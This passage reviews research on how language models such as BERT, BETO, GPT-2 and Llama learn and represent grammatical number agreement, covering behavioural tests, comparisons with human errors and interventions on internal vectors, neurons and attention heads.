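Although relying on particular word pairs may be an alternative to learning a rule, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) argue in *Collocational bootstrapping* that it can also help a model find the right rule.

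A learner of English has to discover that a verb agrees with its subject and not with the nearest noun. Most sentences fit both rules, because the subject is usually the nearest noun. Word pairings can help the learner tell which rule is right. In "the dog on the couch barks", *barks* is more likely to belong with *dog* than with *couch*, because it occurs with *dog* more often. After many such sentences, a learner could work out which position in the sentence determines the verb's form and apply that rule to any noun.

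Hobbs and McCoy tested the idea on small next-word prediction models with two layers and 1.6 million parameters, using artificial English with 40 nouns and 40 verbs. The nouns in each training sentence were either all singular or all plural, as in "the singers by the dancers sing", so no sentence showed directly which noun the verb agreed with. The models received each word form as a single token, with no information about its spelling.

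The researchers varied how predictable the pairings were. Each verb had 30 possible subjects, and the probability of the subject at rank *r* was proportional to 1/*r*^α, a pattern known as a Zipf distribution. The nouns in the prepositional phrases were equally likely at every setting. The exponent α has a large effect on how often each subject appears:

| Exponent α | Most common subject | Second | Tenth |
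|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1.4 | 41% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 83% | 10% | 0.1% |

The test sentences had a noun before the subject and another after it, as in "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts". Hobbs and McCoy varied whether these nouns matched the subject in number and whether the verb had occurred with the sentence's nouns in training.

| Test sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
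| Familiar pairing, all nouns match | near 100% at every α |
| New pairing, all nouns match | high at low α, falling from about 1.4 |
| Familiar pairing, other nouns differ | poor at low α, approaching 100% as α rises |
| New pairing, other nouns differ | near 100% at about 1.4, poor at either extreme |

Only the last type requires the full subject rule. When α is 0, a verb is no more closely associated with its subject than with any other noun in the sentence. All the nouns are equally informative about the verb's number, so the model has no reason to rely on the subject over the others. When α is very high, the model can easily tell which noun goes with the verb, but it can also predict the verb by memorising a few noun-verb pairs, and it fails on new ones.

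At an exponent of about 1.4, a verb's most common subject is about twelve times as likely to appear in the subject position as in any one of the other noun positions. Using the noun in the subject position helps the model predict which verb comes next. There are too many different subjects to memorise easily, so treating singular nouns alike and plural nouns alike also helps. A model that does both follows the subject rule. Word pairs matter here during learning, which is compatible with Wei's finding that a trained BERT model did almost as well on pairs it had never seen as on pairs it had seen.

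Hobbs and McCoy then measured the same exponent in 2.8 million subject-verb pairs from adults' speech to English-speaking children. For the 100 most common verbs, the best fit was 1.43, falling from 1.46 in speech to babies to about 1.25 in speech to seven-year-olds. They warn against reading much into the close match with 1.4, because their artificial language had a tiny vocabulary and far too many prepositional phrases, and the best exponent might be different in a more realistic language. The experiment shows that a learner could use word pairings this way, but not that children do. Children still make agreement errors when another noun comes between the subject and verb, as do models trained on the speech that children hear.

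## Agreement in nonsense sentences and across intervening nouns

An article usually stands next to its noun, so most of the evidence on whether a model can find the right noun at a distance comes from tests of verb agreement. Goldberg's results suggested that BERT did this well. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) found in *Does BERT really agree?* that its success depended heavily on the particular words in the sentence.

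### Nine structures filled with three kinds of words

Lasri and colleagues took nine sentence structures from Marvin and Linzen's templates and tested the smaller BERT model on three sets of sentences for each:

- **Hand-written:** Marvin and Linzen's own sentences, which make sense but use few different words.
- **Wikipedia:** word sequences from BERT's training text with the same order of parts of speech.
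- **Nonsense:** 10,000 sentences per structure, such as "The gift in the origins reflects", filled at random from 2,636 nouns and 444 verbs.

In the nonsense sentences, any noun between the subject and the verb had the opposite number from the subject. The determiners were words such as *the* and *my*, which don't show number. Half the answers were singular, so guessing would score 50%.

BERT did well on the hand-written sentences in all nine structures. The table shows how it did when nonsense sentences replaced them. The verb BERT had to match is in italics.

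| Structure | Example | Accuracy on nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | The boy *laughs* | slightly lower |
| Two verbs joined by "and" | The boy smiles and *laughs* | slightly lower |
| Inside an object relative clause, with or without "that" | The mouse that the cats *chase* runs | slightly lower |
| In a complement clause without "that" | The boy knows the girls *play* | clearly lower |
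| Across a prepositional phrase | The plate near the glasses *breaks* | close to chance |
| Across a subject relative clause | The cat that chases the mice *runs* | close to chance |
| Across an object relative clause, with or without "that" | The mouse that the cats chase *runs* | close to chance |

The complement clause has no attractor, but its beginning is ambiguous because "The boy knows the mathematics" could continue with "lessons". When the researchers added "that", or limited the first verb to ones such as *think* and *believe*, BERT did well again. BERT apparently uses information about which verbs introduce a clause.

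The attractor always had the wrong number, so matching the verb to the nearest noun would have scored 0% on these structures, and matching it to the first noun would have scored 100%. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* criticises BLiMP because the first-noun rule solves all its subject-verb items with attractors. BERT's near-chance scores in nonsense sentences show that it followed neither rule consistently. Perhaps the evidence from the two nouns roughly cancelled out and BERT chose the more common verb form, which would be right about half the time.

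The scores for object relative clauses may be too low. The paper prints one random example per structure, and for "The bombings that the tune picks" it marks *flows* as correct instead of *flow*. If the error is also in the test data, it would have lowered the scores. Accuracy was also close to chance for prepositional phrases and subject relative clauses, whose printed examples are correct.

BERT often did better on the Wikipedia sentences than on the hand-written ones, which Lasri and colleagues take as a sign that it had memorised some word sequences. But the Wikipedia sentences may have been easier because their wording was more natural. Testing BERT on natural sentences written after its training would distinguish between the two explanations.

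### Replacing one word at a time

To find out which words mattered, Lasri and colleagues replaced the word at one position in the Wikipedia sentences with a random word of the same kind, repeating each replacement ten times. In structures without an attractor, accuracy fell only slightly, wherever the new word was.

In structures with an attractor, the largest drops came from replacing the verb that BERT had to match or the words close to it. Replacing the subject had little effect, and so did replacing the attractor in most cases. In a sentence like "The mouse that the cats chase runs", replacing *chase* could cause a larger drop than replacing *mouse*, even though *chase* belongs to another clause and has no grammatical bearing on *runs*.

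Word frequency may explain some of the drop in accuracy when the target verb is replaced, since Wei and colleagues found that BERT often fails when the competing verb form is much more common. It doesn't explain the effect of replacing the neighbouring words, because BERT is still choosing between *runs* and *run*. BERT seems to rely partly on familiar word sequences near the gap.

### Why Goldberg's result was better

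In Goldberg's test, BERT scored 83% on Gulordava's nonsense sentences, far above chance. Those sentences had many different structures and didn't always contain an attractor, so BERT could have failed on the hard ones and still scored well overall. For example, a model that got 92% right on three quarters of the items and 55% on the rest would average about 83%.

The words after the gap probably also contributed. Gulordava's sentences continue after the verb, whereas Lasri's sentences with attractors end there. When Wolf removed the text after the gap, BERT's accuracy on Gulordava's sentences also fell almost to chance. But BERT did well on Lasri's simple sentences, which also end at the verb, so missing text is a problem mainly when the subject is hard to identify.

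BERT also did far better than chance on Wei and colleagues' nonsense sentences, which kept everything from a real sentence except its subject and verb. This fits the results of the one-word replacements, where the words near the gap mattered most.

### People make these errors too

In *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) compared BERT with people on the same nine structures, using 30 nonsense sentences and 30 hand-written sentences for each, 540 in all. Participants saw two versions of a sentence, such as "The admissions sing" and "The admissions sings", and chose the more acceptable one.

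The researchers recruited 300 American native English speakers and kept the answers of 270. Each person judged 36 test items among 64 fillers, which gave about 20 answers per item. To make the nonsense sentences fair, they excluded words that can be either a noun or a verb, very common or very rare words, and sentences that happened to make sense.

People also did worse on nonsense, in every structure except the simplest. Like BERT's, their largest drops tended to be in structures with an attractor, though BERT's drops there were generally larger. People had more trouble than BERT inside an object relative clause, as in "The rhyme that the elders need happens", where the subject *elders* is next to its verb *need*. BERT could use the adjacent noun, but a person has to make sense of one clause inside another.

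Across the nine structures, BERT tended to be more accurate where people were more accurate. The R² (the share of variation in one accuracy that a linear fit to the other explains) was 0.61 for hand-written sentences, 0.65 for nonsense sentences, and 0.52 for the drop in accuracy from hand-written to nonsense. These figures are imprecise because they come from only nine data points. A standard 95% interval for the 0.65 would run from about 0.1 to 0.9.

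The conditions also differed, because people saw both versions in full while BERT had to fill a gap. Some participants performed at chance, perhaps because they weren't paying attention. The researchers removed them, which raised the human average a little.

### Does sensitivity to words mean there is no rule?

BERT does worse on nonsense sentences, even though the agreement rule doesn't depend on meaning. This doesn't show that BERT lacks the rule, because English speakers also do worse on nonsense, and by the same argument they would lack it too. A speaker can know that a verb agrees with its subject and still lose track of the subject in a confusing sentence. People do this even when the sentence makes sense. In "The readiness of our conventional forces are at an all-time low", a well-known example from research on speech errors, the verb agrees with *forces* instead of *readiness*.

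A model can therefore have a rule and still be sensitive to words, but the size of the effect matters. BERT's high accuracy on nonsense sentences without attractors is good evidence that it can match a verb to its subject whatever the words are. Its near-chance scores on nonsense sentences with an attractor give no such evidence, and its success on ordinary sentences with an attractor may depend on familiar wording.

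Lasri and colleagues also reply that human grammar may itself be partly tied to particular words. According to construction grammar, speakers know many patterns, from fixed phrases to fully general rules, so a model whose grammar depends on particular words might still have learned grammar in a human way. This account fits BERT's trouble with complement clauses, since speakers also have to learn which verbs introduce a clause. It fits the one-word replacements less well, because *chase* and *runs* in "The mouse that the cats chase runs" don't belong to any shared pattern that a speaker would need to learn.

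Newer models still show some attraction. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) tested a range of transformers on sentences about a slogan on a poster. When the subject was singular, a plural attractor led the models to assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical *were*. The effect was much weaker for plural subjects. The study found no general effect of attractors in grammatical sentences.

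### Distracting nouns before the subject

An attractor can cause errors even when it doesn't separate the subject from the verb. Chaves and Richter (2021), in *Look at that! BERT can be easily distracted*, gave BERT sentences such as "The engineers handling the asbestos removals from our buildings said the lawyer ___ upset". The subject *lawyer* is directly before the gap, as close to it as a noun is to its article, and the plural nouns are in an earlier clause.

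The 5,040 sentences had up to four extra clauses before the subject. BERT got every item right when there were no extra clauses, as in "The lawyer ___ upset". When clauses were added, the larger BERT model still reliably preferred *was* to *were* after a singular subject, but it showed no reliable preference for the singular forms of *seem*, *become*, *get*, *look* and *sound*. Chaves and Richter point out that "X said Y is" is 100 to 1,000 times as common as "X said Y seems", so BERT may have learned agreement better for the more common combination.

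In a second experiment, the subject was further from the verb, with a long clause about other people before the blank, as in "it was the cousin who people believe I think you said you thought ___ upset". The table shows accuracy on the hardest version.

| Verb | BERT (large) | GPT-2 (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| be | 80% | 100% |
| seem | 68% | 100% |
| sound | 65% | 87% |
| look | 56% | 82% |
| get | 53% | 92% |
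| become | 50% | 72% |

Chaves and Richter argue that such large differences between verbs are evidence against a general rule. They asked 52 people to choose between forms of *be* in the same sentences, and people were right only 77% of the time, slightly less often than BERT. There are no human scores for the other verbs, so it is unclear how much people's accuracy would vary between verbs.

GPT-2 was far less distracted by this kind of noun, but not by other kinds. Warstadt and colleagues found that its accuracy on BLiMP was 22 percentage points lower when an attractor stood between the subject and the verb ("The sisters of Cheryl bake") than when there was no attractor.

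### Galician, Portuguese and German

The closest evidence to Spanish comes from Garcia and Crespo-Otero (2022), in *A targeted assessment of the syntactic abilities of Transformer models for Galician-Portuguese*. They tested three kinds of agreement by masking one word:

- **Number:** a verb after a relative clause, as in *O rapaz que jogava com as raparigas está bem* ("The boy who played with the girls is well").
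- **Gender:** an adjective after the verb, such as *altos* or *altas* ("tall").
- **Person:** a pronoun next to an infinitive whose ending shows the person, a form that Spanish doesn't have.

| Agreement | Galician BERT | Multilingual BERT, Galician | Portuguese BERT | Multilingual BERT, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 97% | 80% | 91% | 88% |
| Gender | 98% | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| Person | 73% | 32% | – | – |

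On number agreement, the single-language models lost little accuracy when the sentence had an attractor but the subject and verb were fairly close, or when it had extra words but no attractor. Accuracy fell noticeably when the sentence had both an attractor and extra words, especially in Galician.

These scores may overstate how well the models track the noun. In the Portuguese example, the article *o* and the verb *jogava* are both singular, so a model could choose *está* without using *rapaz*. Distance is only one source of difficulty, since person agreement was the hardest of the three even though the pronoun was close to its verb. Multilingual BERT almost never chose the second person singular, probably because Wikipedia articles rarely use it.

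Zaczynska, Feldhus and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests*, found that accuracy in German depended more on the structure than on the presence of another noun. Their larger model scored 99% across a subject relative clause and 90% across a prepositional phrase, but only 62% on sentences such as *Der Autor redet mit Menschen und lacht* ("The author talks with people and laughs"). They evaluated complete sentences without masking any word, so the model had the tested verb in its input. This makes the results hard to compare with those for BERT in English.

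### Harder tests for articles

The simplest way to make an article test harder is to put a word between the article and the noun. English adjectives work because they don't show number. On the half of BLiMP's determiner items that include an adjective, such as "those lucky guys", GPT-2 did about as well as people, who scored 85% to 96%.

No separate BERT scores have been published for these items, but its overall score sets a lower limit. *Dynamic Masking Rate Schedules for MLM Pretraining* (2023) reports that versions of BERT scored at least 95.4% across all the determiner items. Even if every error came from the half with an adjective, accuracy on that half would be about 91% or higher. BERT therefore makes few agreement errors in English when an adjective separates the determiner from the noun.

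Bacon and Regier tested determiners and nouns in ordinary sentences from many languages, with 349,073 examples. Accuracy was higher for determiners and for adjectives next to nouns than for verbs. It fell slightly with more distance between the two words and with more nouns in the sentence that had other features. But that analysis combined all kinds of agreement, and the long distances came mostly from verbs, so it doesn't show how distance affects determiners. Algayres and colleagues wrote long-distance items for verbs and reflexive pronouns, but only short-distance ones for determiners.

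German allows a whole phrase between an article and its noun. In *Die die Pflanze liebenden Autoren lachen* ("The authors who love the plant laugh"), the first *die* belongs to *Autoren*, and the singular noun *Pflanze* ("plant") comes between them. Zaczynska and colleagues' larger model scored 96% on such sentences, compared with 99.6% when only an adjective came between, but they varied the verb *lachen*, not the article. Hiding the article instead would still not isolate its agreement with the noun, because the ending of *liebenden* also helps to show the number.

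Spanish adjectives have the same problem, but Spanish has other words that can fill the space without showing number. Newspapers write *la hoy ministra* for a woman who is now a minister, and *hoy* ("today") never changes. Three kinds of item could test different abilities:

| Item with a hidden article | Right answer | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| ___ *hoy ministras* ("the women who are now ministers") | *las* | the noun is not next to the gap |
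| ___ *hasta hace una semana ministras* ("the women who were ministers until a week ago") | *las* | the singular noun *semana* comes first |
| ___ *caja de naranjas* ("the box of oranges") | *la* | a plural noun follows the right one |

Each item needs a counterpart with the numbers reversed, such as *la hasta hace dos semanas ministra*. Phrases with *hoy* usually describe one person, so a model may prefer *la* before them for that reason alone. Scoring the items in pairs would cancel the effect of this preference. Replacing *ministras* with an unlikely noun such as *neuronas* would then show whether the model still predicts an article that agrees with the noun when the phrase makes no sense. None of the studies described here has tested a Spanish model on items like these.

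## How number is represented and used inside the model

BETO chooses the plural article for almost all single-token (*mujeres*), morphemic (*naranja* + *##s*) and non-morphemic (*neuro* + *##nas*) plurals. All three kinds of plural might activate one shared plural feature, which then raises the probability of *las*. Or each kind might have a separate route to the article, such as a stored property of the token *mujeres* and a learned link between *##nas* and plural articles. Both mechanisms would produce the same answers, so researchers have to examine the vectors that the model computes between input and output. They can search for a pattern that distinguishes singular from plural, and change the vectors to see whether the answer changes.

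### The singular-plural axis in BETO

Arnett and colleagues searched BETO's vectors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). This method finds the direction along which two groups of vectors are furthest apart, relative to the spread within each group:

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ_plural − μ_singular)

Here μ is the average vector of a group and Σ is the covariance within the groups. The dot product of *w* and a noun's vector gives the noun's position on the axis.

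They represented each noun by its average vector across the last four of BETO's 12 layers, also averaging over tokens for multi-token nouns. They fitted the axis using only single-token singulars and plurals, so it could not just reflect the number of tokens. They then calculated the positions of three kinds of two-token plural: morphemic, non-morphemic and artificially segmented. All the plurals fell in the same region, away from the singulars. Because the two-token plurals were not used to fit the axis, this is good evidence that their vectors resemble those of single-token plurals along it.

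A second analysis used directions chosen to separate the four kinds of plural from each other. Single-token plurals and non-morphemic plurals each formed a distinct cluster. The natural and artificial morphemic plurals overlapped somewhat, perhaps because both contain the token ##s or ##es. BETO's vectors therefore contain information about both a noun's number and how it was split. This separation is less surprising than the first result, because the method fitted the directions to these four groups and had hundreds of dimensions to work with.

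### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that a noun's vector has only two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and that *mujer* and *mujeres* lie at the averages of the single-token singulars and plurals, which differ by (4, 2). If the spread within each group is the same in all directions, LDA returns this difference. It points in the same direction as (2, 1), so a noun's position on the axis is 2*x* + *y*.

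| Noun | (x, y) | LDA axis: 2x + y | Perpendicular axis: −x + 2y | Possible article log-odds: 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mujer | (−2, −1) | −5 | 0 | −4 |
| mujeres | (2, 1) | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| naranja + ##s | (1, 3) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| neuro + ##nas | (3, −1) | 5 | −5 | 6 |

The LDA axis gives all three plurals the same value, while the perpendicular axis separates them by segmentation, much as in BETO.

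Suppose the model computes the log-odds of the articles as 2*x*. It then chooses the correct article for all four nouns without using *y*. But *y* also differs between *mujer* (−1) and *mujeres* (1), so a researcher could find a direction that separates singular from plural but has no effect on the article.

Removing a direction can show whether the model uses it. If the experimenter removes the part of each vector that lies along the LDA axis, *mujeres* moves to (0, 0), *naranjas* to (−1, 2) and *neuronas* to (1, −2). A model that uses 2*x* + *y* now has log-odds of 0 for all three, so it favors neither the singular nor the plural. A model that uses 2*x* has log-odds of 0, −2 and 2, so it wrongly switches to the singular for *naranjas* but still gets *neuronas* right.

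### Erasing number from BERT

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, carried out this kind of removal on the smaller English BERT model. They trained a linear classifier to predict number from the vectors at one layer, then removed the direction that the classifier used. If θ is the classifier's weight vector, the new vector is

h′ = h − (θ · h / ‖θ‖²) θ

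They trained another classifier on the altered vectors, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a linear classifier could no longer extract number. For nouns, they had to remove between 17 and 70 directions per layer, out of 768.

They then measured how much BERT's verb agreement accuracy fell on Linzen's Wikipedia sentences when they erased number from the subject noun or from the masked verb. The table shows each drop in percentage points.

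| Layer | Erased from the noun | Erased from the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions as a control lowered the score by at most one point at any layer after the input. BERT therefore uses the number information that the classifiers found, and most of that information is no longer at the noun's position by layer 8.

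A classifier could still predict the noun's number almost perfectly from layers 9 to 12, but erasing that information there had no effect on the verb. Arnett and colleagues used the last four layers in their BETO analysis. If BETO transfers number to a masked article at about the same stage, their axis may describe information that the noun's vectors still contain but the article no longer depends on. The timing could differ, because BETO is a different model and its article is next to the noun, but a search for separate routes should include the earlier layers.

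BERT also represents number differently in nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions from a noun did no harm, and neither did erasing the noun directions from the masked verb. So even if all nouns share a plural feature, a different feature may mark a verb or an article as plural.

Lasri and colleagues traced how number information gets from the noun to the verb by blocking attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions. Blocking only the direct connection from the noun to the masked verb, over a range of layers, lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Preventing every position from receiving information from the noun lowered it by up to 40 points, so much of the information evidently travels through other words. The two-word article test has few other positions, so the direct connection may matter more there.

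### Reversing number

Erasure shows that a model needs certain information. Reversing the information is a stronger test, because it should produce a specific wrong answer. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found number directions in BERT by the same repeated procedure and changed the vectors as follows:

h̃ = h − α Σ_j λ_j b_j

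Each *b_j* is one of the number directions, and λ_j is the vector's coordinate along it. Setting α to 1 erases number, and setting it to 2 changes a coordinate of 3 to −3. The strongest results came from using eight directions and an α of 5, which would change the same coordinate to −12.

Hao and Linzen tested BERT on choosing between *is* and *are* after a relative clause, as in "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". Its accuracy was 91.7%. Changing the vectors at every position in layer 8 reduced accuracy to 15.4%, and changing only the subject's vector in that layer reduced it to 57.5%.

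The smaller effect at the subject came from sentences with a second cue, such as "The author that admires the teachers ___ happy", where *admires* is also singular. In these sentences, changing the subject alone had no effect. When the subject was the only cue, changing it in the early layers reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The two-word article test also has only one cue.

An intervention this strong could simply have damaged the model, so Hao and Linzen applied the same change to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT predicted those words as well as before. When they changed eight random directions instead, its perplexity on those words rose by a factor of 53 on average. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes another check for BERT, testing whether an intervention on the subject's number also changes the number of a different noun before the gap.

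### Agreement neurons in masked and next-word models

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, changed individual neurons, the single numbers in the model's internal vectors, instead of removing directions. In a sentence such as "The doctor near the cars ___ it", they replaced one neuron's value with its value from the same sentence with *doctors*. The neuron's effect is the relative change in the ratio P(wrong verb) / P(right verb). If the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the effect is 0.5.

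They tested English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, using multilingual BERT, a masked model for each language, and the multilingual next-word model XGLM. For each type of sentence, they compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects.

| | Multilingual BERT (masked) | XGLM (next-word) |
|---|---|---|
| Same neurons for different English sentence types | yes, to varying degrees | yes, to varying degrees |
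| Same neurons in different languages | rarely | significant overlap, though most neurons differ |
| Neurons needed for the largest effect in simple English sentences | 8.7% | 16.5% |

In both models, the agreement neurons hardly overlapped with those that mattered for common word pairs such as "police officer". This is evidence that the models do not handle agreement as just another set of frequent word combinations.

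Mueller and colleagues found that in every model, the neurons' effects followed one pattern across the layers when the subject and verb were adjacent and another when other words separated them. They could not tell whether these patterns reflect two mechanisms or one mechanism whose output the model uses in two ways. They also found that many neurons in multilingual BERT weakly favoured the wrong verb and largely cancelled the effect of the agreement neurons. A model may therefore contain more information about number than its accuracy suggests.

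The method required every subject and verb to be a single token, so it could compare *mujer* with *mujeres*. In its present form, it could not test whether a plural split into two tokens, such as *naranja* + *##s*, uses the same neurons.

### Is singular the default?

The experiments so far treat singular and plural as two values of equal status. A model could instead mark only plurals and treat every unmarked noun as singular. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found evidence of this in three English next-word models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express each internal vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands.

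Nearly all the features that distinguished singular from plural nouns and affected the verb were stronger for plurals. In the three models' input vectors, the researchers found only one useful feature that was stronger for singulars. On the output side, the smallest model, Pythia-70m, had a feature that favoured singular verbs by default, and plural nouns suppressed it.

A plural feature's effect was measured by giving it the value it had in a matching sentence with the opposite number. A score of 0 means the verb preference did not change, and 1 means it became the same as in the matching sentence. If the preference for a singular verb is −1 after *dogs* and 2 after *dog*, and replacing the feature's value in the *dogs* sentence raises the preference to 0.8, the score is 1.8 / 3 = 0.6. The table gives scores for the strongest feature in sentences such as "The man that the dog sees ___".

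| Model | Plural feature removed from a plural noun | Plural feature added to a singular noun |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.69 |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural feature had more effect than adding it, as if the noun fell back to singular, but in Llama, adding it had more effect. The near absence of singular features is better evidence for a singular default because it holds for all three models.

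It is less clear that BERT also defaults to the singular. In Haley's tests with made-up nouns, the German models mostly mistook plurals for singulars, as such a default would predict, but the English model did better on plurals.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia had several plural features that differed by meaning, including one mostly for people and organisations and one for objects such as lamps and trucks. Gemma and Llama each had one dominant plural feature in all the sentence types tested. The researchers suspect that their autoencoders sometimes split one feature into several, so Pythia's representation of plurals may be more unified than it appears.

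They also found a feature that shifted predictions strongly toward plural verbs when they switched it on at the end of sentences with a relative clause. But in ordinary use, its value there varied with the number of the noun inside the clause, not the main subject, so the model was not using it for agreement with the subject. A successful intervention shows that a feature can change the answer, but researchers must also check that the feature normally varies with the number of the relevant noun.

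### The same attention heads in different languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared subject-verb agreement in 29 languages, including Spanish, using six next-word models. They gave each model the prompt "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", and the model had to supply the verb. They then replaced the output of one attention head (a unit within a layer that passes information between positions) at a time with its output for a different pronoun.

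For each head, they measured how far the replacement moved the model from one verb ending to the other:

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_before) / (Δ_target − Δ_before)

Here Δ is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two endings. If Δ is −2 with the original pronoun and 3 with the other one, and replacing a single head raises Δ to 0, that head's recovery is 2/5, or 0.4.

They then correlated the sizes of these effects across all heads for each pair of languages. Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59. For the contrast that involves only number ("he" and "they"), it was 0.54 from singular to plural and 0.56 in the other direction. A correlation of 1 would mean that the heads had the same relative importance in both languages.

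English verbs change only in the third person singular, so English allows a comparison, within one language, between cases where the verb changes and cases where it doesn't. In all six models, the important heads in English resembled those in the other languages more closely when the verb had to change. This suggests that the models reuse heads across languages for the grammatical operation itself. However, Gidi and colleagues tested only pronouns, in an artificial prompt, and kept only verbs that the model got right.

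Agreement neurons in multilingual BERT rarely overlapped across languages. The difference from the next-word models here may come from the training method, but these models are also far larger, and attention heads are a much coarser unit than neurons.

### Interventions on article choice

The closest evidence on determiners also comes from next-word models. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) examined seven of these models using the English sentence pairs from BLiMP. For each type of pair, they found the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

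The different types of determiner-noun item shared 69% of these units on average. Determiner-noun agreement, subject-verb agreement and the agreement of words such as *himself* shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, and 6% to 8% with other rules. However, the agreement units also shared 13% with units that responded when the researchers replaced a noun or verb without breaking any rule, so some of the overlap may have little to do with grammar.

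Switching off the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average across all of BLiMP's rules, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from less than one point in one model to 21 in another. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test whether the shared units in particular are necessary for agreement.

None of the studies described here has tested how changing a masked model's internal vectors affects its choice of article. Those that changed the vectors of BERT or related models examined verbs instead, as did the tests on newly learned nouns in Qwen3-VL. Arnett and colleagues did not alter BETO's vectors and leave such tests to future work.

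An experimenter could find the number directions in BETO from single-token pairs such as *mujer* and *mujeres*, then reverse them in every token of naranja + ##s, neuro + ##nas and mujer + ##es, one layer at a time. If all plurals share one feature, *la* should become more probable than *las* by a similar margin before each of them. If the model uses separate mechanisms for split plurals, the same change should affect *mujeres* much more. The experimenter could also check the probabilities of *el* and *los*, because changing only number should leave the nouns feminine.
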